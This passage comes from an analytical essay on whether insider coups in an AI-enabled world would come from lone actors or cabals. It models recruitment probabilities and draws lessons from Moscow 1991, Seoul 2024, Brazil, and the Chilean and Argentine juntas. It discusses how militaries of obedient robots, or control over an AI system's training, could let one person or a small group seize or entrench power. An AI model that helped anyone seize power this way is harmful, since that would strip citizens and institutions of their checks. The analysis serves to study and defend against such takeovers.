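If each of 20 insiders independently has a 5% chance of being willing, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chance that exactly one is willing is 38%, so the chance of at least two is 26%. A pair must therefore be about 2.4 times as likely to succeed as a lone plotter before pairs pose the larger risk. If a lone plotter would succeed one time in ten, a pair would have to succeed almost one time in four, even if willing partners always find each other and nobody reveals the plot.

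The figure of 2.4 comes from comparing a company where willing insiders always act alone with one where they act only in pairs. Insiders might instead take a partner whenever one exists and act alone otherwise. Lone plots would then arise only in the 38% of cases with exactly one willing insider, and a pair would need to be only 1.4 times as likely to succeed as a lone plotter for pairs to pose as much risk as lone plots.

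The last column of the table could describe a company where AI systems do the work of most staff and only five people still have the necessary access. A willing insider there would rarely have a willing colleague, so a pair would need ten times a lone plotter's chance of success to pose the same risk. This assumes that the five are no more willing than anyone else, but people who have risen to the top of an AI company may well want power more than the average employee does.

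### When the unwilling talk and the willing know each other

A plot can also leak after two people have joined forces. If each person has a 5% chance of leaking it per year, as the Gunpowder Plot suggests, a pair that needs a year and a half has about a 14% chance of exposure. If a lone plotter runs no such risk, as Machiavelli thought, the advantage the pair needs rises from 2.4 to about 2.8.

Looking for a partner may be more dangerous for a conspirator than having one. Hagen quotes a paper on accounting fraud by Dai and Handley-Schachler, who observe that people whom conspirators approach may report them. Suppose that one willing insider among the 20 sounds out colleagues in random order, and that each unwilling colleague has a 10% chance of reporting him. The chance that a pair forms before anyone reports him is then only about 13%, half the earlier figure, and the required advantage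 doubles to about 4.8. Recruiting also ends some lone plots, because an insider who has been reported can hardly carry on alone, so a company could be safer if would-be usurpers looked for partners.

A sensible plotter would choose whom to ask first. Catesby approached relatives and old comrades, and people who are close tend to be willing or unwilling together. Suppose the 20 insiders are ten pairs of close friends. Each person still has a 5% chance of being willing, but if one friend is willing, the other has a 50% chance of being willing too. The chance of at least one willing person falls to 54%, while the chance of at least two rises to 29%, so a pair now needs only 1.8 times a lone plotter's chance of success to pose the same risk. There is a 22% chance that both friends in at least one pair are willing, and those two would not have to approach anyone else.

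A shared ideology can have a stronger effect. Suppose nobody in four companies out of five would attempt a coup, but in the fifth a common belief makes each of the 20 insiders willing with probability 25%, so the average is still 5%. The chance of finding at least one willing insider in a company picked at random drops from 64% to about 20%, because the willing people are concentrated in a fifth of the companies. The chance of finding at least two is also about 20%, so a pair needs hardly any advantage over a lone plotter to pose the larger risk. The chance of finding at least three rises from 7.5% to 18%.

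Recruiting is also easier in the fifth company. If each unwilling colleague still has a 10% chance of reporting him, a plotter who asks around at random would find a partner before anyone reported him about 77% of the time, compared with about a third of the time if willingness were spread evenly across companies. Clustering also weakens a rule that two people must approve a sensitive action, because the rule relies on two willing people being harder to find than one.

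These examples keep average willingness at 5%, but being in a group may also change how willing people are. Experiments on cheating in groups can test whether it makes them bolder, which would favour cabals further.

Catesby's men were closely connected. At least eight of the thirteen were related to another plotter by blood or marriage, and five had taken part in the Earl of Essex's failed rebellion in 1601. These ties help explain how he could approach a dozen people over twenty months without, as far as is known, being reported by anyone who refused. But the same families had relatives and patrons in the House of Lords, and someone most likely wrote the Monteagle letter to save one of them. Conspirators at an AI company might be just as close, and might believe just as firmly that they were rescuing their country from a bad government. If they expected to take power without killing anyone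 they knew, they would not have this reason to send a warning.

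## Moscow 1991 and Seoul 2024: orders that were not carried out

The Moscow coup of August 1991 and South Korea's martial law of December 2024 got further than the Gunpowder Plot, which ended before anyone lit the fuse. In both cases, the plotters kept their plans secret until they were ready, sent troops into the capital and announced that they were in charge. Eight officials jointly led the Moscow coup, which collapsed in three days. The attempt in Seoul was a self-coup by President Yoon Suk Yeol that lasted about six hours. Both attempts depended on troops overpowering the people inside a parliament building, which the troops did not do in either city.

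### Three days in Moscow

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, was on holiday in Crimea in August 1991. On the 20th he was due to sign a treaty that would give the Soviet republics much of the central government's power. On the 18th a delegation of senior officials arrived and asked him to declare a state of emergency or hand his powers to the vice-president. He refused, and they left him under guard with his telephones cut off. Early the next morning, state radio announced that Gorbachev was ill and that the eight-member State Committee on the State of Emergency had taken over.

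| Member | Office | Armed forces under him |
|---|---|---|
| Gennady Yanayev | Vice-president, now calling himself acting president | None directly |
| Valentin Pavlov | Prime minister | None directly |
| Dmitry Yazov | Defence minister | The army |
| Vladimir Kryuchkov | Chairman of the KGB, the security service | KGB troops and commandos |
| Boris Pugo | Interior minister | Police and interior troops |
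| Oleg Baklanov | First deputy chairman of the Defence Council | None |
| Vasily Starodubtsev | Chairman of the Peasants' Union | None |
| Alexander Tizyakov | President of an association of state enterprises | None |

Tanks entered Moscow that morning. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, was at a country house outside the city. Commandos from the KGB's Alpha unit were waiting nearby, but nobody ordered them to arrest him, and he drove to the Russian parliament building, the White House. There he climbed onto a tank, called the committee's actions illegal and appealed for a general strike. A few tank crews changed sides. When the committee gave a press conference in the afternoon, Yanayev's hands shook. Pavlov, Yazov and Kryuchkov stayed away, so Pugo was the only man on the platform who commanded armed forces. The state television news that evening showed Yeltsin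 on the tank.

By 20 August, tens of thousands of people had gathered around the White House to protect it. Generals planned an assault for the early hours of the 21st, but the Alpha officers who would have led it refused to take part. Pavel Grachev, the commander of the paratroopers, was in contact with Yeltsin's side while helping to plan the attack. Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the head of the air force, urged Yazov to withdraw. Three young men died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles in a nearby underpass, but the assault never began. In the morning Yazov ordered the troops out of Moscow. Pugo shot himself before he could be questioned. The authorities arrested the other seven, and the Russian parliament amnestied them in 1994.

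Yazov could move tanks around Moscow until the end, because driving to a crossroads commits a soldier to very little. But he and Kryuchkov lost control of the mid-level commanders who would have had to order an attack on civilians.

The committee's hesitation made this worse. Its members had expected Gorbachev to give in, and they had no good plan for a refusal. According to participants' later testimony, Yanayev proposed on the evening of 20 August that the committee publicly deny any intention of storming the White House, while generals were preparing to storm it. Each minister with troops could also hope that another minister's men would go in first. A defence minister acting alone would at least have been clear about his own decision. But he would have needed the same Alpha officers, and nothing suggests that they would have obeyed him more readily than a committee of eight.

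### One night in Seoul

Yoon had been fighting with an opposition-controlled National Assembly for two years, and he planned his response with a small circle. According to the Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol sentenced to life for leading insurrection*, the Seoul Central District Court found that his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, worked with him from the early stages. So did Noh Sang-won, a former head of military intelligence who held no office at the time but helped to mobilise intelligence officers.

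Three serving commanders also prepared in advance, according to 최's (2026) report on their trial, *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년*. Yeo In-hyung, the head of military counterintelligence, met Yoon and Kim several times and made notes about arresting 14 prominent people, where to hold them and how to secure the election commission's servers. Moon Sang-ho, the head of military intelligence, planned with Kim and Noh to detain election officials. Lee Jin-woo, who commanded the capital's defences, wrote a memo the day before about using a counterterrorism unit to seal off the Assembly.

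Preparations may have begun in October, when the military flew drones over Pyongyang. A court has found that Yoon ordered the flights to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. His lawyers say the flights were a response to North Korean balloons carrying rubbish.

Most of the government learned of the plan the day Yoon declared martial law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026), he called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly before he went on television, and several, including Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, testified that he told them his decision without asking for their views. The two police chiefs whose officers would surround the Assembly also found out that day. Yoon put Park An-su, the army chief of staff, in charge of martial law, but the court found too little evidence that Park had taken part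 in the planning.

Yoon announced martial law at about 10.30 p.m. A decree in Park's name banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. The constitution lets the Assembly cancel martial law by a majority of all its members, or 151 of 300, so Yoon had to keep the number of lawmakers who met below 151.

Police closed the gates and, once they had seen the decree, tried to keep everyone out, including lawmakers, some of whom climbed over the fence. Soldiers arrived by helicopter, and some broke windows to get into the main building. The judgment that removed Yoon from office, published in The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, records that he ordered the special forces to "break down the door and pull out those inside" because the lawmakers did not yet have the numbers to vote. He also told Lee to have them carried out one by one. According to the indictment,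 as reported in CNA's *South Korea ex-commanders jailed up to 18 years over martial law*, he told Lee that troops could shoot if necessary.

The soldiers did not clear the chamber. At about one in the morning, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law. The troops began to leave, and the cabinet lifted martial law at about half past four. Soldiers or police could have prevented a majority by removing only 40 of the 190 lawmakers.

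Several people at different levels held back. Lee passed on the order to drag lawmakers out, but he had told his men to go unarmed. Park forbade the special forces to use tasers or blank rounds. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who led one of Lee's units, later testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. The Constitutional Court credited citizens who resisted and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. The word "passive" is accurate, since nobody is known to have arrested a superior or turned his weapons on the plotters.

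### What the courts have decided so far

In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. It rejected his claim that martial law was only a warning to the opposition, because he had set no time for the troops to withdraw. But it noted that his plan was not very elaborate and that the troops had used little direct violence (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Ex-President Yoon found guilty of leading insurrection, sentenced to life*, 2026).

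Most of the insurrection cases are still open. The table shows their status in early December 2026, based mainly on Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*.

| Defendant | Role in December 2024 | Insurrection sentence | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol | President | Life | Appeal ruling due 26 January 2027 |
| Kim Yong-hyun | Defence minister | 30 years | Appeal ruling due the same day |
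| Noh Sang-won | Civilian, former intelligence commander | 18 years | Appeal ruling due the same day |
| Yeo In-hyung | Counterintelligence commander | 18 years | First verdict, September 2026 |
| Lee Jin-woo | Capital defence commander | 15 years | First verdict, September 2026 |
| Moon Sang-ho | Military intelligence commander | 12 years | First verdict, September 2026 |
| Park An-su | Army chief of staff | 10 years | First verdict, September 2026 |
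| Kwak Jong-keun | Special forces commander | 9 years | First verdict, September 2026 |
| Cho Ji-ho | National police chief | 12 years | On appeal |
| Kim Bong-sik | Seoul police chief | 10 years | On appeal |
| Han Duck-soo | Prime minister | 23 years, cut to 15 | Supreme Court overturned the appeal ruling and sent the case back |
| Park Sung-jae | Justice minister | 25 years | Cut to 9 on appeal |
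| Lee Sang-min | Interior minister | 7 years | Raised to 9 on appeal |

The prosecution has asked the appeal court to sentence Yoon to death. He is also serving a final seven-year sentence for offences including bypassing his cabinet and using his bodyguards to resist arrest. In the drone case, an appeal court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23 on 4 December (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026). Kim also received 23 years, and Yeo received 10.

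Yoon has been fully acquitted in one case, on a perjury charge. Prosecutors said he lied when he testified that he had always meant to hold a cabinet meeting. In their account, he called only six ministers at first and sent for more at Han's suggestion, to make up a quorum. The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026) reports that the judges found the allegation unproven. Whether Yoon intended to consult anyone that night therefore remains partly unsettled, but he did fail to let ministers deliberate.

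Although several people were convicted, Yoon's attempt was closer to a single-leader takeover with knowing accomplices than to a takeover by a cabal. In Korean law, someone can join an insurrection on the spot, without any agreement, by understanding its purpose and helping anyway. The district court convicted the two police chiefs on this basis, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon's defense minister gets 30 years as others face prison* (2026) explains. The chiefs planned nothing and, as far as is known, nobody promised them a share of power. Kim, Noh and Yeo did plan with Yoon, but the court described them as helping a president to paralyse his opponents and did not describe an agreement to rule together.

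Fewer people may end up convicted as accomplices. In November 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in Han's case that martial law had been unconstitutional, but it narrowed the crime of insurrection. A defendant must now have been at least willing to accept the overthrow of the constitutional order, and knowing that it might happen is not enough. Trial courts had already acquitted 15 of the 56 people charged with insurrection, most of them lower in rank. However, holding back does not guarantee safety from prosecution. A second team of prosecutors has charged Colonel Cho, whose testimony about the bridge had helped persuade the public that his superiors were guilty.

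### Brazil in 2022: two refusals out of three

Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election in October 2022. According to the country's Supreme Federal Court, he and his defence minister then showed the heads of the armed services a draft decree that would have used emergency powers to overturn the result. Marco Antônio Freire Gomes of the army and Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior of the air force refused to support it. The court found that Almir Garnier of the navy had offered his forces. Bolsonaro never issued the decree.

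In September 2025 a panel of five judges voted four to one to convict Bolsonaro and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. It also convicted seven of his allies. Garnier received 24 years, and the others included the defence minister and Walter Braga Netto, the general who had been Bolsonaro's running mate. Freire Gomes and Baptista testified as witnesses.

This case lies between a cabal and a single-leader takeover. Several senior people knowingly worked together, and the court treated them as members of one criminal organisation. They could expect to keep their influence if the plan worked. But the plan was meant to keep one man in the presidency, and nobody else had a claim to rule with him.

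In Brazil, Bolsonaro approached three commanders. Two refused, but neither made the approach public at the time, and they described it to the police more than a year later. An incumbent president may be able to sound people out more safely than Catesby could, because a general who reports him has to do so to a government the president still runs.

### Officers join the side they expect to win

In *Seizing Power*, which Davidson summarised for Filan, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is usually a coordination game, in which each officer's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. He contrasts this with a battle, which the stronger side wins, and an election, in which officers back the side whose politics they prefer. In a coordination game, obedience and desertion are both stable, because officers will obey a government they dislike as long as they expect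 others to obey it, and will abandon one they like once they expect others to.

An example with invented numbers shows why so many officers wait. Suppose an officer loses 9 if he fights for the losing side and 2 if he does nothing, whoever wins. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, his expected loss is 9(1 − p) if he joins it and 9p if he resists. He therefore joins only if p is above 7/9, or 78%, and resists only if p is below 2/9, or 22%. In between, he stalls by asking for written orders or taking a longer route.

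Singh's data support the idea that rank matters, since senior officers are best placed to shape what others expect. He studied 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. About two thirds of those led from the top of the armed forces succeeded, compared with roughly 40% of those led by middle-ranking officers and fewer than a third of those led from the lower ranks. These figures don't show whether the number of leaders matters, because coups by a lone general and by a committee of generals both count as coups from the top. Senior officers may also succeed more often because they can wait for a better moment. Cases like Yoon's are outside the sample, since a president who extends his own power isn't overthrowing a government.

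A group at the top can still give a signal that one person can't. Suppose the officer in the example starts with p at 50% and then learns what the three service chiefs have decided. Each chief, judging independently, has an 80% chance of backing a coup that will succeed and a 40% chance of backing one that will fail. One chief's support raises p to 67%, so the officer still waits. Support from two raises it to 80%, and he joins. Support from all three raises it to 89%. The effect is much weaker if two of the chiefs are following the third, because their support then adds no new information.

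Disagreement among the chiefs is just as informative. If two support the coup and the third refuses, p falls back to 57%. If one supports it and two refuse, as in Brazil, p is 18%, and an officer who knew about the split would resist. Such disagreement is a weakness of groups. Members of the Moscow committee held some of the country's highest offices, but everyone in the country could see who had missed the press conference.

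One person can sometimes make a group appear to support a coup when it doesn't. In his interview with Filan, Davidson described a common tactic from Singh's book, in which the plotter calls the senior officers to a meeting and announces that all of them have agreed to a coup. Some may have given vague encouragement and others none, but when nobody objects, each concludes that the rest have agreed. Bolsonaro's meetings failed because somebody objected. The claim also has to be believable, and a president known to have quarrelled with his generals would struggle to make it.

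A president starts with a different advantage, in that people normally obey him. Many police in Seoul closed the gates because a decree required it. But officers then had to weigh Yoon's orders against what everyone could see on live television, as lawmakers climbed fences and gathered to vote. Once the Assembly voted, officers had a lawful reason to leave and could reasonably expect others to do the same.

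### If machines had gone to the Assembly

Forethought argues that robots loyal to a single leader could make all this persuasion unnecessary. It also says that a usurper might need to control only a fraction of the forces, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

Seoul is a useful test of this claim because many of the people Yoon needed are known by name. The table shows what obedient machines might have changed.

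| Task | Who had it | What happened | Effect of obedient machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the cabinet's approval | Ministers | Yoon informed them and went ahead | None |
| Keep lawmakers out | Police | Many got in, some over the fence | Large |
| Clear the chamber | Special forces and capital defence troops | They entered the building but removed nobody | Large, and probably decisive that night |
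| Arrest 14 people | Counterintelligence officers | They tried to locate them but made no arrests | Some, mainly in finding them |
| Take over the election commission | Intelligence troops | They held the building and photographed its computers | Small |
| Govern afterwards | Civil servants, courts, businesses | Never reached | Little without much wider automation |

A small number of machines could have prevented the vote if they were able to remove 40 lawmakers from a building, even if almost everyone else in the armed forces was human. Yoon lost because he needed people to act and they did very little. If machines had acted for him, that passivity would have helped him, because the same reluctant officers would have had to attack the machines to stop him. In the example above, an officer does this only if he gives the coup less than a 22% chance of success. Davidson's idea that 10% of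 military AI systems could win while the other 90% did nothing also depends on inaction helping the coup, and it works just as well if the other 90% are people.

This would have been harder in Moscow, where the committee faced tens of thousands of people outside the White House. Clearing them would have meant killing many. Robots might have done it, but a massacre could have led officers who had not yet taken sides to oppose the committee. Yoon needed much less force, at least for the first few hours.

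### Does this help one person more than a group?

Automation seems to favour a single leader at this stage because it makes a group's stronger signal less valuable. A robot that is loyal to one person will obey an isolated president as readily as a popular one.

The existing chain of command also ends with one person. Davidson told Filan that under current American law it might be entirely legal to program military robots to follow the commander-in-chief. The eight men in Moscow could not have asked openly for an army that obeyed a committee. If Soviet forces had consisted of robots loyal to the president, the committee would have locked up the one man those robots obeyed. It might have cut him off from the robots and gotten them to accept Yanayev as acting president, but that would have required forging authority rather than persuading generals. Robots loyal to the head of state would therefore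 protect him against a cabal of ministers but make a self-coup easier for him.

A group regains some of its advantage over a single leader if no one person controls all the machines. Yazov, Kryuchkov and Pugo commanded separate forces. If the army, the police and the security service bought systems from different suppliers and gave different people authority over them, a usurper would need either a way into each system or a partner in each institution. The partners would also have to be sure that each system obeyed the right person, and know how long it would continue to. A defence minister who helped a president automate the army could make himself unnecessary. Kim Yong-hyun did not run that risk, because the president still needed him to command human troops.

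Training the robots to obey the law above any individual would help, but the police in Seoul also thought, or at least could say, that they were following the law. A South Korean president may declare martial law, and the district court accepted that a declaration alone is not an insurrection. A robot at the gate would have had to recognize within minutes that no decree can suspend the Assembly. This is one of the easier cases, because the constitution gives the Assembly the power to end martial law. A system trained to treat any properly issued order as lawful would still have shut the lawmakers out, and for longer than the police did. That kind of obedience also helps an incumbent more than it helps a small group without legal authority.

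Forethought does not expect full automation overnight. Until then, the danger will depend more on which jobs people still do than on how many. An army with robots in a tenth of its posts could be more dangerous than one with robots in half of them, if the tenth includes the units that guard the capital and the half only drive lorries and run supply depots.

People would also keep some control over the machines, because somebody has to charge them, load them and release them from their base. A maintenance officer who wanted to wait and see could claim to have found a fault. The plotters would have to win these people over or work around them, so they would still face a much smaller version of Singh's coordination game. In a small team whose members know each other, a leader may find it easier to make it seem that everyone has agreed. But each member is harder to replace at short notice, and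 one refusal could keep the machines in their hangar until the vote was over.

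## Argentina and Chile: whether a junta becomes rule by one person

The Moscow committee collapsed before its eight members had to settle which of them would rule. A junta that survives its first days has to settle this, and the economist Gordon Tullock argued in *Autocracy* (1987) that it usually ends with one man in charge. Sooner or later a member tries to take over. If he succeeds, the junta is finished. If he fails, the others remove him, and since the junta can shrink but not grow, one man should eventually be left.

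How quickly a junta becomes rule by one person depends partly on whether it replaces members who are removed. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that some member of a four-man junta tries to take sole power, that one attempt in ten succeeds, and that a member who fails is removed. If the junta fills each vacancy, there is an 18% chance that one man will be ruling after ten years. If it fills none, the chance is 41%, because three failed attempts also leave only one man.

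Economists have since answered Tullock with a formal model of which small groups hold together, and the juntas in Chile and Argentina offer a historical check. The commanders of the armed services seized power in Chile in 1973 and in Argentina in 1976. In both juntas each seat belonged to a service, so when a commander left, another officer from his service replaced him.

### Chile: one president and four signatures

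The coup of 11 September 1973 against President Salvador Allende brought four men to power: Augusto Pinochet of the army, José Toribio Merino of the navy, Gustavo Leigh of the air force and César Mendoza of the Carabineros, the national police. Pinochet presided over the junta because he led the largest service. He said at first that the others would take their turn, but they never did.

| Date | What changed |
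|---|---|
| June 1974 | The president of the junta receives executive power, while the junta keeps the power to make laws and amend the constitution |
| December 1974 | Pinochet becomes President of the Republic and still presides over the junta |
| 1976 | The junta exempts its own members from the armed forces' retirement rules |
| July 1978 | Leigh leaves, and Fernando Matthei replaces him |
| March 1981 | A new constitution takes effect, and Pinochet gives his seat on the junta to another army general |
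| October 1988 | Voters reject Pinochet's bid for eight more years as president |

The decree of June 1974 also required the junta to decide unanimously, and Pinochet needed its agreement to appoint ministers and senior judges. Unanimity makes a large difference in a group this small. If Pinochet proposed a law that strengthened him, and each of the other three members had an independent 70% chance of agreeing, it would pass 34% of the time under unanimity and 78% of the time if three votes out of four were enough.

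Outsiders could not tell how much these rules mattered, because the junta met in secret. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Chile* (1985) concluded that power lay with the junta and, within it, especially with the president. The political scientist Robert Barros started the research for *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002) with a similar view. He then read the transcripts of the junta's meetings from 1973 to 1990, which a retired officer lent him, and more than 300 volumes of paperwork on the junta's laws. He concluded that Pinochet had never dominated the other commanders in the way most scholars believed. When Pinochet tried to add legislative power to his executive power, the heads of the navy and the air force stopped him, and the 1980 constitution was the compromise that ended the dispute.

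Leigh had been Pinochet's most open opponent in the junta. He resented Pinochet's growing power and wanted an earlier return to civilian rule, according to Country Studies' *Imposition of Authoritarian Rule*. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights lists his July 1978 departure as a resignation, but histories of the period generally describe a dismissal. The junta's statute let a member leave only through death, resignation or permanent incapacity, so the other three members declared him unable to continue. Most of the air force's generals left with him.

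Leigh's removal looks like the first half of Tullock's mechanism, in which a member challenges the leader, fails and is forced out. But Pinochet needed the support of Merino and Mendoza to remove him, and the air force kept its seat and its veto. Leigh's replacement, Matthei, was less hostile, though Pinochet still could not make laws alone.

Pinochet left the junta in 1981, but he could dismiss the general who represented the army there, so he could still block any law through that general. Because laws required unanimity, each of the other three members could stop Pinochet from taking more power, but he could also stop them from taking back the power he already had.

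Power-sharing within Chile's junta protected nobody outside it. Barros shows that when the four men agreed, no court restrained them, and judges did little for the victims of the repression after the coup. A group whose members share power can still be as brutal as a single dictator.

### How the commanders limited Pinochet in 1988

The constitution gave Pinochet eight years as president and then required a plebiscite on a single candidate. The three commanders and the head of the police had to choose that candidate unanimously. If they could not agree, the National Security Council would decide by simple majority. The council had eight members for this vote, including one added specially for it, and the navy, the air force and the police held only three of the votes. Pinochet had a vote and controlled the army's. The other commanders could have embarrassed him by withholding their support,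 but they probably could not have kept him off the ballot. They nominated him in August 1988.

They had more influence over whether the vote would be honest. The junta could no longer change the constitution by itself, because any amendment now needed its own plebiscite. A constitutional court also reviewed the laws that filled in the details. One of the junta's bills would have let an independent electoral tribunal begin work only after the plebiscite on the presidency. In 1985 the court ruled that the tribunal had to oversee that plebiscite, and the junta complied.

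On 5 October 1988, about 56% of voters said no to Pinochet. The government was slow to release the results, and late that night Matthei told reporters outside the presidential palace that the "no" side seemed to have won. By Matthei's later account, Pinochet then asked the commanders to sign a document giving him emergency powers, and Matthei refused. Pinochet left the presidency in March 1990.

Barros concludes that a dictatorship can be bound by its own rules when several people hold power, because none of them can change the rules alone. The night of the plebiscite fits this, but the commanders were also under other pressure to concede. The opposition had its own count of the votes, and millions of people had just voted. If Pinochet had won narrowly through fraud, Matthei would have faced a harder choice, and nobody knows what he would have done.

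### Argentina: three services and a president they could dismiss

The Argentine junta of March 1976 consisted of Jorge Rafael Videla of the army, Emilio Massera of the navy and Orlando Agosti of the air force. It dissolved Congress, removed the judges of the Supreme Court and took the power to amend the constitution. The junta chose Videla as president under a statute that, as the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights recorded, made the junta the supreme organ of the nation and let it appoint the president.

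The services then divided the state among themselves. In the first cabinet, the army, navy and air force held two ministries each, and civilians ran the economy and education. The services also shared out the provincial governorships. A commission of nine officers, three from each service, reviewed draft laws, and the junta settled serious disagreements. The services ran much of the repression separately, with their own detention centres. At the trial of the commanders in 1985, the judges held each man responsible for what his own service had done, rather than holding the junta jointly responsible for everything.

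This arrangement made it hard for the president to commit the government to anything. In December 1978, Argentina came close to war with Chile over islands in the Beagle Channel. The two foreign ministers agreed to ask the Pope to mediate, and Videla supported the plan. By most accounts, the junta overruled him within hours. Argentine forces were moving into position when a new approach from the Vatican gave the junta a reason to hold back.

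Massera had pressed from the start for a president who did not also command the army, an arrangement Argentines called the "fourth man". He succeeded in 1978, when Videla retired from active service but remained president. In September 1979, a delegation from the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights met Videla and the junta of Roberto Viola, Omar Graffigna and Armando Lambruschini, none of whom had been a member in 1976. In Chile, three of the junta's four founding members still held their seats then.

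| President of Argentina | Term | Did he command the army? | How his term ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jorge Rafael Videla | March 1976 to March 1981 | Until 1978 | He completed it |
| Roberto Viola | March to December 1981 | No | The junta dismissed him |
| Leopoldo Galtieri | December 1981 to June 1982 | Yes | His fellow generals forced him out after defeat in the Falklands War |
| Reynaldo Bignone | July 1982 to December 1983 | No | He handed over to an elected president |

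Viola lasted about eight months. His willingness to talk to civilian politicians annoyed the commanders, and he had no troops of his own to resist them. Galtieri took the presidency and kept command of the army, as Pinochet had done, but lost both posts within days of the surrender in the Falklands. Argentina had four presidents in under eight years and never came under one man's lasting control.

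### Why only one of the presidents became a fixture

Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014), in *Military Rule*, draw on earlier work by Karen Remmer to explain both cases. A general who becomes president but stays in active service decides which of his fellow officers are promoted and which retire. Pinochet had this power over the army for 16 years, and within a few years the officer corps owed its careers to him. Juntas that want to keep ruling as a group often make the president retire from active service. Argentina's junta did so in 1978, whereas Chile's exempted its members from retirement.

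Remmer's other sign of personal rule is control of the security services. Chile's secret police, the DINA, formally answered to the junta, but its director took orders from Pinochet. No Argentine president had anything comparable, because the army, navy and air force each kept their own intelligence branch.

Both explanations are about appointments, which take years to have their full effect. Pinochet had to wait for colonels to become generals. A member of a cabal who controlled the training of its AI systems might achieve the same result with a single new version, and would face less resistance because nobody would have to retire.

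The Chilean commanders' vetoes, on the other hand, were backed by the obedience of their own services, not only by the constitution. Merino's sailors obeyed Merino, whatever Pinochet thought of him. If three people seize power with one AI system that takes instructions from a single account, the two without the account have no similar backing for their votes. Their position would be closer to Viola's in December 1981. Separate AI systems, each taking instructions from only one member, would be more like the Chilean services, at least while none was much more capable than the rest.

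Two countries are limited evidence, and they are hard to compare because Argentina lost a war while Chile fought none. But they suggest an ending that Tullock's argument leaves out, in which the members of a junta give up power instead of expelling one another or submitting to one man. Geddes and colleagues report that regimes run by a group of officers often negotiate their withdrawal from government, partly because officers care about keeping the armed forces united. These regimes also change leaders unusually often, mostly because fellow officers remove the incumbent. Dictatorships run by a single officer more often fall to an uprising, an insurgency or an invasion.

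### How rulers escape their allies

Dictators have good reason to fear the people around them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them (68%) in coups, and popular uprisings removed 32. The share of all dictators removed by insiders is lower than 68%, because these figures leave out those who died of natural causes or left office under their own rules.

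Even when allies can do this, power sharing often decays. Svolik's explanation is that allies cannot see clearly what the ruler is doing. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that he is gathering power at their expense. He then gives a relative command of a brigade, which he would be twice as likely to do if he were gathering power as if he were not. Their estimate should rise to only 33%, and few people would risk their lives in a coup on those odds. After a second such appointment the estimate is 50%, and after a third it is 67%. By then the ruler has three loyal brigades, and a coup that might have succeeded earlier may be hopeless.

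In *The Rush To Personalize*, Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin doubt that this is a complete explanation, because many of the important steps are easy to notice, such as a president's creation of a new paramilitary force. They argue that personal rule often advances in sudden jumps after a failed coup. The failure shows the ruler which allies are disloyal, gives him a reason to act and discourages the remaining allies from trying again. Some of them may support his measures, since they would have lost their own positions if the coup had succeeded.

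They introduce the argument with Libya. Muammar Gaddafi and other young officers overthrew the monarchy in 1969 and ruled through a 12-member Revolutionary Command Council. In the early 1970s Gaddafi seemed to be losing influence. He gave up the post of prime minister in 1972 and his remaining administrative duties in 1974. A faction of the council tried to overthrow him in 1975 and failed. He then cut the council to five members, abolished it in 1977 and began to fill sensitive army posts with men from his own tribe. This is close to what Tullock described, except that it took one failed coup rather than several.

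Timoneda and colleagues tested the argument more widely with data on dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010, using a measure of personal rule that can change from year to year. They compared countries that had a failed coup with a weighted average of similar countries that had none. Personal rule rose sharply after failed coups. It did not rise in the same way after failed assassinations or the outbreak of civil war, which suggests that a threat from inside the regime matters more than danger in general. One weakness is that the measure counts purges, so a ruler who arrests the plotters and changes nothing else will still score somewhat higher. Part of the rise may therefore be the immediate reaction to the coup.

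Other researchers think a ruler who survives a coup may share more power to calm his opponents. Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell found that failed coups could promote democracy, but Chin reanalysed their data and found that only some successful coups had this effect.

### The group that seizes power

A third explanation is how united the group was before it took power. In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Geddes, Wright and Frantz use data that cover about 280 dictatorships between 1946 and 2010. They argue that a leader has the most room to concentrate power when the group behind him was already divided when it seized power, because he can then bargain with each faction separately.

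Suppose a leader needs the support of two of four factions. If all four negotiate together, they might hold out for half of the important posts. If they distrust one another, he can offer two of them a tenth of the posts each, and each knows that a rival will accept if it refuses. He ends up with 80% of the posts instead of 50%, without expelling anyone.

This helps to explain why the other Chilean commanders could resist Pinochet. A disciplined navy negotiates through one admiral, so a president cannot easily win over its captains one by one. It also implies that a cabal's chances of continuing to share power are partly determined before it acts. Three executives who have worked together for years and promised to consult one another would be harder to divide than three strangers whom a chief executive recruited separately.

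Jun Koga Sudduth found, in research cited by Timoneda and colleagues, that leaders who take power in a coup are more likely to purge rivals in their first few years, while the coalition that brought them to power is still loyal and their enemies are in disarray. A junta's members might therefore be in most danger from their own leader soon after the coup, when they feel safest.

### Counting regimes by their founders

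A regime's present form is weak evidence of how many people founded it, which is a problem for Kastner's view that many prominent dictatorships look like one-person takeovers. Researchers also disagree about how to classify the present form. Geddes and colleagues explain that scholars use "military rule" for three things: any dictatorship led by an officer, a dictatorship in which a group of officers can limit the leader, and a dictatorship by one officer whom nobody can limit. A country can therefore count as military rule in one data set and not in another.

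| Regime | Who seized power | Is its leader an officer? | Could other officers limit him? |
|---|---|---|---|
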